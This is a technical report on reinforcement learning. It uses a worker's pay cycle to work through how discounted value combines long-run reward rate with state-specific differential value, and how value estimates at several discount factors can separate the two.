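# Using values at several discount factors to separate reward rate from state value

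## Reward rate, value and why the two are hard to tell apart

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward is a single number, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Many agents also learn to estimate how much reward will follow each state, and use those estimates to choose between actions.

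Such an estimate mixes the agent's long-run reward rate, which is the same in every state, with how much better or worse than usual its current state is. This does little harm when the agent chooses its next action, because the reward rate adds the same amount to every option. It becomes a problem when a researcher finds a reward-related signal in a trained network or an animal's brain and wants to know what the signal measures.

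### A worker's pay

Suppose a worker receives 3 coins every third day and nothing in between. Each step is a day, and the three states are payday, the day after payday and the day before payday. The worker's policy is to turn up. The job has no end date, so it is a continuing task rather than one that splits into episodes, as a series of chess games does. The numbers come from a three-state loop in *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate the same point.

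The total pay from a job that never ends is infinite, whichever day the worker starts. One remedy is to use the reward rate, ρ, which is the average reward per step that a policy earns in the long run. Here it is 1 coin a day. Some papers call ρ the gain.

The other remedy is to give later rewards less weight. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to just under 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a coin today counts as 1, a coin tomorrow as 0.9, a coin the day after as 0.81, and a coin thirty days from now as about 0.04. The discounted value of a state, V, is the expected sum of all future rewards from that state, weighted this way.

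The discount factor γ can represent a preference for early money or the risk that everything stops, both of which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) mention in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. If the worker's firm has a 10 per cent chance of closing at the end of each day, the worker's expected total pay before it closes equals the discounted value at γ = 0.9. If there is no such risk and the worker is not impatient, γ does not describe the job. Naik and colleagues treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm, so a designer can use several discount factors on the same task.

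### What a steady reward is worth

Suppose first that the pay came evenly, ρ coins every day. Its discounted value would be

S = ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + γ³ρ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum. So S = ρ + γS, which gives

S = ρ/(1−γ).

The multiplier 1/(1−γ) is called the horizon, H. It is the total weight that a discount factor gives to all future steps, and it equals 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Steps beyond H still count, and at γ = 0.9 about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step.

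The worker is actually paid three coins every third day, so the three states have different values. On payday, the coins arrive after delays of 0, 3, 6 and so on, which makes the value 3/(1−γ³). The day before payday has γ times the payday value, and the day after payday has γ² times the payday value because the next payment is two days away.

| State | V at γ = 0.5 | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.99 | Differential value |
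|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday | 3.4 | 11.1 | 101.0 | +1 |
| Day after payday | 0.9 | 9.0 | 99.0 | −1 |
| Day before payday | 1.7 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Rate term, ρ/(1−γ) | 2 | 10 | 100 | |

The average of the three values in each column is exactly the rate term. More generally, Naik (2024) states in *Demystifying Discounting*, a lecture on continuing tasks, that the average of the discounted values over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, is ρ/(1−γ) at any discount factor.

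The last column gives the differential value of a state, h (also called bias), which is how much more or less total reward the state leads to than the reward rate alone would give. If the worker starts on payday and we subtract 1 coin a day from the pay as it accumulates, the running surplus goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on, which averages 1. If the worker starts on the day after payday, the surplus repeats −1, −2, 0, which averages −1. In a less regular job the surplus would normally settle to a single figure, but here it cycles forever, so we take its average as h.

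Discounted value is then roughly the sum of the two parts:

V(s) ≈ ρ/(1−γ) + h(s).

Naik and colleagues trace this to a 1962 theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell. The approximation omits an error term that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the worker's case, it gives 11, 9 and 10 at γ = 0.9, against true values of 11.1, 9.0 and 10.0. It is less accurate at γ = 0.5, where it gives 3, 1 and 2, against true values of 3.4, 0.9 and 1.7.

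At γ = 0.99 the states differ by at most 2 coins in about 100. Nearly all of the number is rate.

### Why the two rise and fall together

A second job has the same pay cycle plus an allowance of 1 coin every day, which doubles the reward rate to 2. The differential values do not change, since the allowance raises each day's pay and the average by the same amount. But the discounted values at γ = 0.9 become 21.1, 19.0 and 20.0, so the worst day in the second job has a far higher value than the best day in the first. The two jobs' values overlap only at a short horizon, such as γ = 0.5, where the first job's payday (3.4) is worth more than the second job's day after payday (2.9).

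Imagine that a researcher records some signal while an agent works in many such jobs, and asks whether the signal follows the reward rate or the discounted value. The answer depends on how far those two differ across the data. Let the reward rates have a standard deviation of σ_ρ, and let the differential values have a standard deviation of σ_h and be independent of the rates. If V is just Hρ + h, with the higher-order terms ignored, then the correlation between value and rate is

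Hσ_ρ / √(H²σ_ρ² + σ_h²).

With σ_ρ = 0.5 and σ_h = 1, so that states vary twice as much as rates do, the results are these.

| γ | Horizon | Standard deviation of the rate term | Correlation of V with reward rate | Correlation of V with differential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 0.9998 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.99, the state-specific part accounts for one part in 2,501 of the variance of value, which is too little for any realistic recording to distinguish a value signal from a reward-rate signal.

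The independence assumption simplifies the calculation, and the figure for γ = 0.5 is rough because the ignored terms are not small there. Neither caveat makes reward rate and value easier to tell apart at long horizons. Choosing jobs with similar pay helps less than one might hope. Even if the standard deviation of the reward rates is cut fiftyfold, from 0.5 to 0.01, the correlation at γ = 0.99 is 0.71.

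A more promising approach is to stay within one job and measure the signal from day to day. If it is reliably higher on payday than on the day after, it includes something specific to the state. But the true reward rate is constant within a job, so day-to-day changes can't show whether the signal is discounted value, which includes a rate term, or differential value, which doesn't. The researcher would have to vary the rate to detect it, and then rate and value would be correlated again.

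### Reading a signal inside an agent

Some networks are designed to output value estimates. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Atari games with a network that feeds one shared representation of the state to a separate small output layer for each discount factor. Each of these layers is a value head, an output trained to estimate value at one discount factor. Someone reading a value head at least knows what it was trained to estimate.

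More often there is no labelled output, and the researcher has to fit one afterwards, usually with a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, plus a constant, with weights fitted to predict a chosen quantity. Researchers already use probes to look for value. For example, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for expected reward in the hidden states of language models and reports a small set of "value neurons".

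A probe can predict its target well by using something that is only correlated with it. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to a robot-control network, and it explained 95 per cent of the variance in how much of a task remained. Yet when they changed the object named in the robot's instructions, which should have changed the answer, the probe's output hardly changed. They concluded that it was probably relying only on the camera images. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) raises a similar doubt about decoding value. In a grid world, where value falls with distance from the reward, a linear decoder could predict value fairly well from the agent's location alone.

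Reward rate is another such correlate, and it is strongly correlated with value. In the example above, if a network contained a perfect estimate of the reward rate but no information about individual states, a probe could still explain 96 per cent of the variance in value at γ = 0.9 and 99.96 per cent at γ = 0.99. A researcher who looked only at the fit would report that the network represents value.

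The agent may also keep a separate estimate of the reward rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) explains that agents that learn differential values must maintain a running estimate of average reward and update it along with the values. Naik and colleagues recommend adding such an estimate to discounted methods too. A probe could therefore detect either the rate estimate or the values.

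### Why the difference matters

Reward rate measures how well things are going overall, and also how much reward is lost by taking longer over something. Suppose the worker has an errand to run, during which the pay cycle stands still. Finishing it in τ days takes effort worth 4/τ coins, because working faster is more tiring, and each day spent on it forgoes ρ coins of pay. The total cost, 4/τ + ρτ, is lowest at τ = √(4/ρ), wherever the worker is in the pay cycle. The worker should therefore take two days over the errand when ρ is 1 coin a day, and one day when it is 4. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, describe the same trade-off for a rat deciding how quickly to press a lever.

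On the other hand, the reward rate doesn't show which states are more desirable, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out when introducing differential value. Someone who takes over the worker's job on payday comes out 2 coins ahead, on average, of someone who takes it over a day later, even though both earn 1 coin a day in the long run.

A high signal can therefore reflect a high reward rate even when the agent is in a bad state. On the day after payday in the second job, the worker is in the worst state of that job, but the reward rate is twice that of the first job. The discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 199, compared with 101 on the first job's payday. The value is higher because the second job has a higher reward rate, so it would be wrong to read 199 as a sign that the agent had just reached a good situation.

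Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Lloyd and Dayan describe proposals that link its brief bursts to errors in predicting value and its slowly changing background level to the reward rate. Under these proposals, dopamine would carry both kinds of information.

Some existing agents already learn values at several discount factors, which could be used to separate reward rate from state value. Besides the Atari agents with several value heads, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained a grid-world agent that learns separate values at ten discount factors. Nine of these have horizons that double from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth has no discounting.

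The proposal is to compare an agent's value estimates at several discount factors. Raising the horizon from 10 to 100 multiplies the reward-rate term by ten and barely changes the part specific to the state, so the comparison can separate the two. It also suggests a test for an unknown signal, since value, unlike reward rate, should grow with the horizon.

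## How discounted value splits, and how several discount factors recover the parts

The approximation V(s) ≈ ρ/(1−γ) + h(s) keeps only the first two terms of an infinite series. The later terms shrink as the horizon grows, but they limit how accurately comparing values at different discount factors can separate reward rate from differential value.

The series describes one fixed policy in a task whose rules don't change. It also requires that the agent, wherever it starts, ends up in the same set of states and keeps returning to all of them. Such a set is called a recurrent class, and a policy with only one is called unichain. A unichain policy has the same reward rate from every starting state (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025, *Revisiting Value Iteration*). If the worker fell by chance into one of two lifelong jobs with different pay, there would be two recurrent classes, and the rate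 term would depend on the starting state.

### Deriving the series

Let x_t(s) be the expected reward t steps after state s, minus the reward rate. On the worker's payday, x₀ is 3 − 1 = 2, x₁ and x₂ are both −1, and the pattern then repeats. Every expected reward is ρ plus one of these surpluses, so the discounted value is

V(s) = ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …) + x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …

The first part is exactly the rate term, and the rest is specific to the state. For γ close to 1, γᵗ is roughly 1 − t(1−γ), which turns the state-specific part into

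(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + …) − (1−γ)(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + …).

The first bracket is the differential value h. Call the second bracket, with its minus sign, c. Expanding γᵗ to higher powers gives the remaining terms:

V(s) = ρ/(1−γ) + h(s) + (1−γ)c(s) + (1−γ)²e(s) + …

Since 1−γ is 1/H, the same series in terms of the horizon is

V(s) = ρH + h(s) + c(s)/H + e(s)/H² + …

The coefficient c depends on when the surpluses arrive. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020), an agent chooses between an action that gives a reward of 2 and then 0, and one that gives 0 and then 2. It continues the same way after either choice. Both actions have a reward rate of 1 and a differential value of 0.5, but their discounted values at γ = 0.99 are 100.502 and 100.482. Receiving the 2 one step later lowers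 the discounted value by 2(1−γ) = 0.02, so c differs by 2 between the actions.

The sums in the brackets converge if the starting state matters less and less over time. In the pay cycle it never stops mattering, because the starting day determines when every later payday falls. *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes Under the Doeblin Conditions* (Kadota, 1979) covers such cases by averaging the running totals over a full cycle, just as we averaged the worker's running surplus of 2, 1, 0 to get a differential value of 1.

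For a cycle it is easier to get c from a recursion. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step, r(s), plus γ times the expected value of the next state, s′. Putting the series into both sides of that equation and matching terms gives

h(s) = r(s) − ρ + E[h(s′)]

c(s) = E[c(s′)] − E[h(s′)],

where E means the average over possible next states. Adding a constant to every h leaves the first equation true, as Mustafin and colleagues point out, and the same goes for c in the second. The missing condition is that each must average zero over the states the policy visits. For the worker this gives c = 2/3 on payday and −1/3 on each of the other two days. With the extra term, the series gives a payday value of 10 + 1 + 0.067 = 11.067 at γ = 0.9, against a true value of 11.070.

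### Where the series came from

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) looks for the best policy when later rewards count as much as early ones, and treats this problem as the limit of discounted problems as the discount factor approaches 1. The two-term approximation first appeared in this paper, according to Dewanto and Gallagher.

Miller and Veinott published the full series in 1969. They proved that it holds whenever γ is close enough to 1, and that each coefficient can be computed in finitely many arithmetic operations (summarised in Katehakis and Rothblum, 1996, *Finite State Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*). In a separate 1969 paper, Veinott used the coefficients to rank policies, first by reward rate, then by differential value to break ties, then by the next coefficient, and so on. In a task with finitely many states, the comparison needs only finitely many coefficients. This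 let Veinott construct a policy that Blackwell had proved to exist without showing how to find it.

These papers use an interest rate, i = (1−γ)/γ, where machine-learning papers use 1−γ. Kadota also discounts the first reward by one step, so the left-hand side becomes γV:

γV(s) = ρ/i + h(s) + i·v₁(s) + i²·v₂(s) + …

Most papers call this result a Laurent series, which is a series that includes a negative power, as ρ/i does here. Kadota's formula finds the coefficients by repeatedly taking differential values. The differential value of the rewards is h. If we treat h as a reward and take its differential value, we get −v₁, and doing the same with −v₁ gives v₂. When we convert back to powers of 1−γ, c = h + v₁. Starting on payday, h takes the values 1, −1, 0, whose running totals 1, 0, 0 average 1/3. So v₁ is −1/3 and c is 2/3, as before.

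### An identity that holds at every discount factor

The rule that a policy's values average exactly ρ/(1−γ) does not depend on the series, and its proof is short.

Pick a step at random from a very long run. The state at that step and the state one step later have the same probabilities, since shifting a very long run by one step makes no difference to how often each state occurs. The average value is therefore the same at both steps; call it V̄. Averaging both sides of V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] gives

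V̄ = ρ + γV̄, and so V̄ = ρ/(1−γ).

Dewanto and Gallagher give this argument and credit the identity to a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues, while Naik cites Sutton and Barto's textbook for it. The identity also gives the missing condition on the coefficients. If the average of V equals the rate term for every γ, then h, c and every later coefficient must each average zero.

The weights in the average have to match how often the policy visits each state. If half of a researcher's recordings come from payday and a quarter from each of the other days, the average value at γ = 0.9 is 10.27, which implies a reward rate of 1.027 instead of the true 1. Dewanto and Gallagher note more generally that other weightings, such as the probabilities of starting in each state, give only an approximation.

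With a representative sample of states, one discount factor is enough to split the value. The average of V gives ρ, and V(s) − ρH gives h(s) with an error of c/H. Comparing two states at one discount factor doesn't even require knowing ρ, because the rate term cancels in the difference between their values. A second discount factor makes it possible to split one state's value at one moment without a representative sample of the others.

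### What discounted learning converges to

So far V has been the true value of a policy. An agent has to learn it, commonly by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the agent computes a prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It then moves its estimate for the current state slightly in the direction of the error. In the linear version, the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, and learning adjusts the weights. One feature is usually constant across states.

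Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, compared this method with average-reward TD learning, which estimates ρ separately and subtracts it from each reward. They analysed a fixed policy with no rigid cycle, so their proof does not strictly cover the worker's job. After enough learning, the discounted estimates average exactly ρ/(1−γ) over the states visited. This holds at every γ, even if the features are too crude to represent each state's true value. Subtracting that average leaves values that approach the average-reward solution as γ approaches 1, apart from a constant that does not affect comparisons between states.

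The constant feature makes this possible by replacing the separate estimate of ρ, but it can also slow learning. At γ = 0.99, the constant part of the estimate has to reach 100ρ, yet a given prediction error moves it no further than it would move an average-reward learner's estimate of ρ, which only has to reach ρ. Measured as a reward rate, the constant part therefore learns a hundred times more slowly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that if the constant feature is made larger as the horizon grows, the two methods behave almost identically during learning too. They suggest that a badly scaled constant, rather than discounting itself, may explain why some earlier experiments favoured average-reward methods.

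### Two discount factors, two unknowns

Suppose an agent has two value heads with horizons H₁ and H₂, where H₂ > H₁, and they give the current state values V₁ and V₂. Both need to be evaluation heads, which estimate the value of the policy the agent follows. A control head estimates the value of the policy that is best for its own discount factor, so two control heads may evaluate different policies. In another of Schneckenreither's examples, the best policy earns 1 per step if γ is below about 0.80 and 2 per step if γ is above it.

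If we ignore c/H and everything after it, the two heads give two equations:

V₁ = ρH₁ + h

V₂ = ρH₂ + h.

Solving them gives an estimate of each unknown:

estimated ρ = (V₂ − V₁)/(H₂ − H₁)

estimated h = (H₂V₁ − H₁V₂)/(H₂ − H₁).

On a plot of value against horizon, the estimated rate is the slope of the line through the two points, and the estimated differential value is where the line meets the vertical axis. These formulas, and the error and noise calculations below, were derived from the series for this report, not taken from a published source.

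The neglected term c/H is the main source of error. It adds c/H₂ − c/H₁ to the difference V₂ − V₁, which equals −c(H₂ − H₁)/(H₁H₂). Dividing by H₂ − H₁ leaves an error in the rate of

−c/(H₁H₂) = −c(1−γ₁)(1−γ₂).

The same substitution in the second formula gives an error in the differential value of about

c(1/H₁ + 1/H₂) = c(2 − γ₁ − γ₂).

With one head, the natural estimate of the reward rate is (1−γ)V, which has an error of about (1−γ)h, where h is the differential value. At a horizon of 100, that error is about 1% of h. Adding a head with a horizon of 10 removes this error term and leaves an error of c/1000.

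There is another way to see why the second head helps. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, derive an exact relation between one policy's values at two discount factors. In its simplest form it is

V₂(s) − V₁(s) = (γ₂ − γ₁) E[V₂(s′) + γ₁V₂(s″) + γ₁²V₂(s‴) + …],

where s′, s″ and s‴ are the next three states. Dividing by H₂ − H₁ turns the right-hand side into a weighted average of (1−γ₂)V₂ over future states, with weights that fade over the shorter horizon. So the two-head estimate of the rate at one state is the same as the long head's one-head estimate, averaged over the states the agent is about to visit. It does part of the averaging that would make the answer exact, without anyone having to record those states.

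### The worker's pay cycle

In powers of 1−γ, the payday value of 3/(1−γ³) is

1/(1−γ) + 1 + (2/3)(1−γ) + (1/3)(1−γ)² + …,

which confirms that ρ = 1, h = 1 and c = 2/3. Exact values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 give the following estimates.

| State | Rate from γ = 0.9 alone | Rate from γ = 0.99 alone | Rate from both | True h | h from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday | 1.107 | 1.010 | 0.9993 | +1 | +1.077 |
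| Day after payday | 0.897 | 0.990 | 1.0003 | −1 | −1.037 |
| Day before payday | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.0004 | 0 | −0.041 |

The single head at γ = 0.9 is about 11 per cent too high on payday and 10 per cent too low the day after. The estimate from the two heads together is within 0.1 per cent on every day. On payday the formula predicts an error of −(2/3) × 0.1 × 0.01, or −0.00067, and the actual error is −0.00070. The payday estimate is slightly low because the weighted average over future states begins with the day after payday, which has the lowest value of the three days.

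The errors in each column add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the on-policy identity applies to each head separately and the estimators only add and subtract heads. The identity also ensures that the estimated h has the correct average of zero, which the recursion for h alone would not.

The differential values are less accurate than the rates, with errors of up to 0.077 on a scale where the states range from −1 to +1. They still rank the states correctly, but the pay cycle is very short compared with the horizons.

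If a worker instead receives 30 coins every thirtieth day, the reward rate is still 1, but h is now +14.5 on payday and −14.5 the day after, and c on payday has risen from 2/3 to about 75. In such cycles, h grows in proportion to the length of the cycle and c grows with its square. With the same two heads, the estimated rates on those two days are 0.932 and 0.940, and the estimated differential values are +22.0 and −7.9. The long head alone gives rates of 1.153 and 0.861, so the second head still improves the rate estimates. The differential values have the right signs but are badly wrong in size. With horizons of 100 and 1,000, the payday estimates improve to 0.999 for the rate and 15.3 for the differential value.

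Both horizons, especially the shorter one, need to be long compared with the patterns in the task. If the reward rate drifts, there may be no horizon that is long enough for the patterns and short enough that the rate stays nearly constant over it.

### Three or more discount factors

A third head can go into either of two calculations, depending on whether noise or the neglected terms are the bigger problem.

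The simplest method is to fit a straight line to value against horizon by least squares, again reading ρ from the slope and h from the intercept. When the heads are noisy, the extra point reduces the effect of chance errors. But the true curve includes a c/H term that a straight line can't match, and adding a short-horizon head increases the resulting error. For the worker on payday, adding a head at γ = 0.8 (a horizon of 5) to the original two changes the estimated rate from 0.9993 to 0.9989 and the estimated differential value from 1.077 to 1.118.

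The other calculation fits c as well. Multiplying the series by 1−γ gives

(1−γ)V = ρ + (1−γ)h + (1−γ)²c + …,

which is an ordinary polynomial in 1−γ. The reward rate is its value at 1−γ = 0. One head treats the polynomial as a constant, two heads extend a straight line to zero, and three heads extend a parabola. In terms of the original values, the parabola amounts to solving V = ρH + h + c/H for three unknowns. Its leading error in the rate is e(1−γ₁)(1−γ₂)(1−γ₃), where e is the coefficient after c. Each additional head multiplies the size of the error by another factor of 1−γ and replaces the last coefficient with the next.

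For the original pay cycle, heads with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 now give reward rates of 1.00007, 1.00001 and 0.99992. The payday differential value is 0.992.

Cancelling more terms also amplifies noise, because it requires taking differences between differences. Tang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used short-horizon values to approximate long-horizon ones. In a ten-state task, they approximated values at γ = 0.8 from values at γ = 0.2. When the estimates were built from sampled rewards, adding terms first reduced the error, then increased it slightly. The best number of terms was lower when the short-horizon values were noisier.

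### How noise in the heads affects the estimates

Suppose each head has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the estimated rate is then

√2/(H₂ − H₁),

and that of the estimated differential value is

√(H₁² + H₂²)/(H₂ − H₁).

Horizons of 10 and 100 give an error of 0.016 in the rate and 1.12 in h. Horizons of 50 and 100 give 0.028 and 2.24, about twice as much, because the points are closer together, which makes the line through them less certain. With horizons of 10 and 100, the estimate of h is 1.11V₁ − 0.11V₂, which is mostly the short head's value with a small correction from the long head. With 50 and 100, it is 2V₁ − V₂, which doubles the short head's error and adds all of the long head's.

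The next table sets this noise beside the systematic error on the worker's original payday.

| Horizons and method | Systematic error in rate | Noise in rate | Systematic error in h | Noise in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, one head | +0.107 | 0.100 | | |
| 100, one head | +0.010 | 0.010 | | |
| 10 and 100, two heads | −0.0007 | 0.016 | +0.077 | 1.12 |
| 50 and 100, two heads | −0.0001 | 0.028 | +0.020 | 2.24 |
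| 5, 10 and 100, straight line | −0.0011 | 0.013 | +0.118 | 0.77 |
| 5, 10 and 100, also fitting c | +0.0001 | 0.027 | −0.008 | 2.61 |

At this noise level, the long head alone estimates the rate with a systematic error of h/100 and noise of 0.01. Its typical combined error is smaller than that of the 10-and-100 pair when h is between about −1.2 and 1.2. The pair is better if states differ a lot, or if the researcher can average many visits to the same state, which reduces the noise but not the systematic error.

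The differential values are less reliable. Their noise is 1.12, which is much larger than the systematic error of 0.077 and also larger than the difference between payday and an average day. No choice of two horizons can bring the noise in h below 1 here, because the short head's error is always multiplied by at least 1. Getting below that would require more precise heads or repeated measurements.

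### Choosing the discount factors

If every head were equally noisy, a wider gap between the horizons would reduce the noise in both estimates. Lengthening the long horizon would widen the gap and also reduce the systematic error. The short horizon would be a compromise, since lengthening it would reduce the systematic error but narrow the gap.

Equal noise is unrealistic because long-horizon values add up more uncertain rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the variance of learning signals such as policy-gradient estimates rises with 1/(1−γ). If each head's error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of its horizon (0.1 at a horizon of 10 and 1 at 100), the pair has noise of 0.011 in the rate and only 0.16 in h. The noise in h is low because h depends mostly on the short head, which is now precise. Under the same assumption, horizons of 50 and 100 give noise of 0.022 in the rate and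 1.41 in h.

If noise grows in proportion to the horizon, extending the long horizon also helps much less. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 while keeping the short one at 10 cuts the noise in the rate only from 0.011 to 0.010, compared with 0.016 to 0.0014 when both horizons have equal noise. With proportional noise, the noise in the rate depends on the ratio between the horizons and cannot fall below 0.01.

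For the differential value there is now a best short horizon. If the long horizon is much longer, the systematic error in h is about c/H₁ and the noise is about √2·k·H₁, where k is the noise as a fraction of the horizon. The sum of their squares is smallest when

H₁ = √(|c|/(√2·k)).

At k = 0.01, this is about 7 steps for the three-day pay cycle and about 73 for the thirty-day one. So a pair of discount factors that suits one task can be a poor choice for another, even if the heads are equally good in both.

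The heads' errors may also be correlated, because heads that share most of a network, as in the Atari agents that Fedus and colleagues trained, could easily make similar mistakes about the same state. If both heads are wrong by the same amount, the error cancels from the rate and goes entirely into h. When each head has noise of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, horizons of 10 and 100 give noise of 0.005 in the rate and 1.01 in h, while horizons of 50 and 100 give 0.009 and 1.18. The correlation removes most of the extra noise that close horizons would otherwise add to h. If neighbouring heads share more of their errors than distant ones do, a moderate gap between horizons may be better than a wide one.

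By contrast, when a shared error grows in proportion to the horizon, the two-head formulas put all of it into the rate and none into h, because it changes the two values in the same way as a real difference in reward rate. Naik and colleagues show how such an error could arise in an agent that subtracts an estimate of ρ from its rewards. An error of k in that estimate shifts every value by k/(1−γ).

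Unfinished learning produces an error that fits neither pattern. Suppose values start at zero, and the long head's average has reached only 50 of its eventual 100 while the short head's has converged to 10. The estimated rate is then about 0.44 instead of 1, and every state's estimated differential value is too high by about 5.6.

The on-policy identity provides a check for this. The estimated differential values should average zero over a representative sample of states, but here they would average 5.6. If both heads had instead reached the same fraction of their final values, that average would still be zero, but the estimated rate would be lower than the average reward the agent received, which the researcher can measure directly.

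## What happens when reward rates change or episodes end

To distinguish reward rate from value, a researcher needs to see the rate change, but a single policy in an unchanging task has only one long-run rate. The short-term rate does change within a task, but value depends on it differently than on the long-run rate.

Suppose the worker's firm pays 2 coins a day in busy spells and 1 coin a day in slack spells. This replaces the three-day pay cycle to keep the arithmetic simple. Each day there is a 1 per cent chance of a switch, so a spell lasts 100 days on average. Each kind of spell is a context, and its local rate is the reward per step while it lasts. The local rates are 2 and 1, and the long-run rate is 1.5 in both contexts.

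An average over a limited time falls between the two kinds of rate. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) proves that a policy's expected average reward over T steps differs from its long-run rate by at most the spread of its differential values divided by T. The spread here is 50 coins, as calculated below. Over 5,000 days, the expected average must therefore be within 0.01 of the long-run rate of 1.5. Over 100 days, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to exclude any possible average. The expected average over those 100 days is 1.72 starting from a busy day and 1.28 starting from a slack one.

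### Value when contexts switch

Let the local rates be ρ₁ and ρ₂, let p be the probability of a switch at each step, and suppose that the agent always knows the current context. The two values are then

V₁ = ρ₁ + γ[(1−p)V₁ + pV₂]

V₂ = ρ₂ + γ[(1−p)V₂ + pV₁].

Averaging the two equations gives the long-run rate divided by 1−γ, as before. Subtracting the second from the first gives

V₁ − V₂ = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) + γ(1−2p)(V₁ − V₂),

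and so

V₁ − V₂ = (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(1 − γ(1−2p)).

The table shows this gap for local rates that differ by 1.

| γ | Horizon | No switching | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 33.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 833 | 47.7 |
| Ceiling as γ approaches 1 | | none | 5,000 | 50 |

The ceiling exists because the advantage of starting in a busy spell fades. After t days, a worker who started in a busy spell can expect to earn (1−2p)ᵗ coins a day more than one who started in a slack spell. This advantage shrinks each day by a fraction 2p, twice the switching probability, because a switch reverses the advantage instead of ending it. Without discounting, the daily advantages add up to 1/(2p), or 50 coins.

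A true value signal can therefore fail a scaling test if the tester expects the gap to grow tenfold whenever the horizon does. With p = 0.01, the first tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the gap by 4.0 and the second by only 1.4. Since a rate signal should give a factor of one, the tester would probably take 1.4 as evidence for a rate signal.

The two-head formulas have the same problem. Horizons of 10 and 100 give estimated rates of 1.64 in a busy spell and 1.36 in a slack one, when the local rates are 2 and 1. Horizons of 100 and 1,000 give 1.51 and 1.49, which are close to the long-run rate the formulas are meant to recover. The difference between the contexts then appears in the differential values, which are +25 and −25. So a context behaves like a reward rate at short horizons and like an ordinary state at long ones. The gap between the two contexts' values reaches half its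 limit at a horizon of 49.

For the gap to stay within 10 per cent of the stationary law, the average spell has to last about 18 times as long as the longest horizon, or 18,000 steps at γ = 0.999. However, advice on choosing a discount factor favours long horizons. According to *EVAL* (2025), discounting finds the best policy accurately only if the horizon is longer than the task's mixing time, roughly the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. An agent built on that advice may already have a horizon at which the gap has begun to level off.

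A running estimate of reward rate also depends on its time window. The simplest rule that Naik and colleagues describe moves the estimate a fraction β of the way towards each new reward. The estimate settles on the long-run rate if β shrinks on a suitable schedule, but if β stays fixed, old rewards fade over about 1/β steps and the estimate follows the recent rate. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses this kind of moving average in a robot-control agent.

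In the worker's firm, a 10-day moving average differs between the two contexts by 0.85 coins on average, a 100-day one by 0.34 and a 1,000-day one by 0.05. Each figure is the value gap at the same horizon divided by that horizon. A longer time scale widens the gap between contexts in a value signal but narrows it in a moving average.

### Other patterns of change

*What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2024) proves a result for any fixed policy that includes two contexts as a special case. If the expected size of a pattern of rewards across states is multiplied by λ at each step, discounted value contains that pattern multiplied by 1/(1−γλ). A reward common to all states never fades, so λ = 1 and the multiplier is the horizon, 1/(1−γ). For the difference between two contexts, λ = 1−2p. If busy and slack spells have different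 switching probabilities, the sum of those probabilities replaces 2p. If the local rate drifts around its average instead of jumping, its correlation from one step to the next can often serve as λ.

The components of value in a single task can depend on the horizon differently. In a three-state example from *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022), one component grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, one grows towards a ceiling and one doesn't grow.

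### Tasks that end

Suppose the worker has a fixed contract that pays ρ coins a day and has n days left. The missing payments after the contract are worth γⁿ times an endless stream, so the value is

V = ρ(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ).

With ρ = 1, this gives the following values.

| Days left | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 50 |
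| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Contract never ends | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

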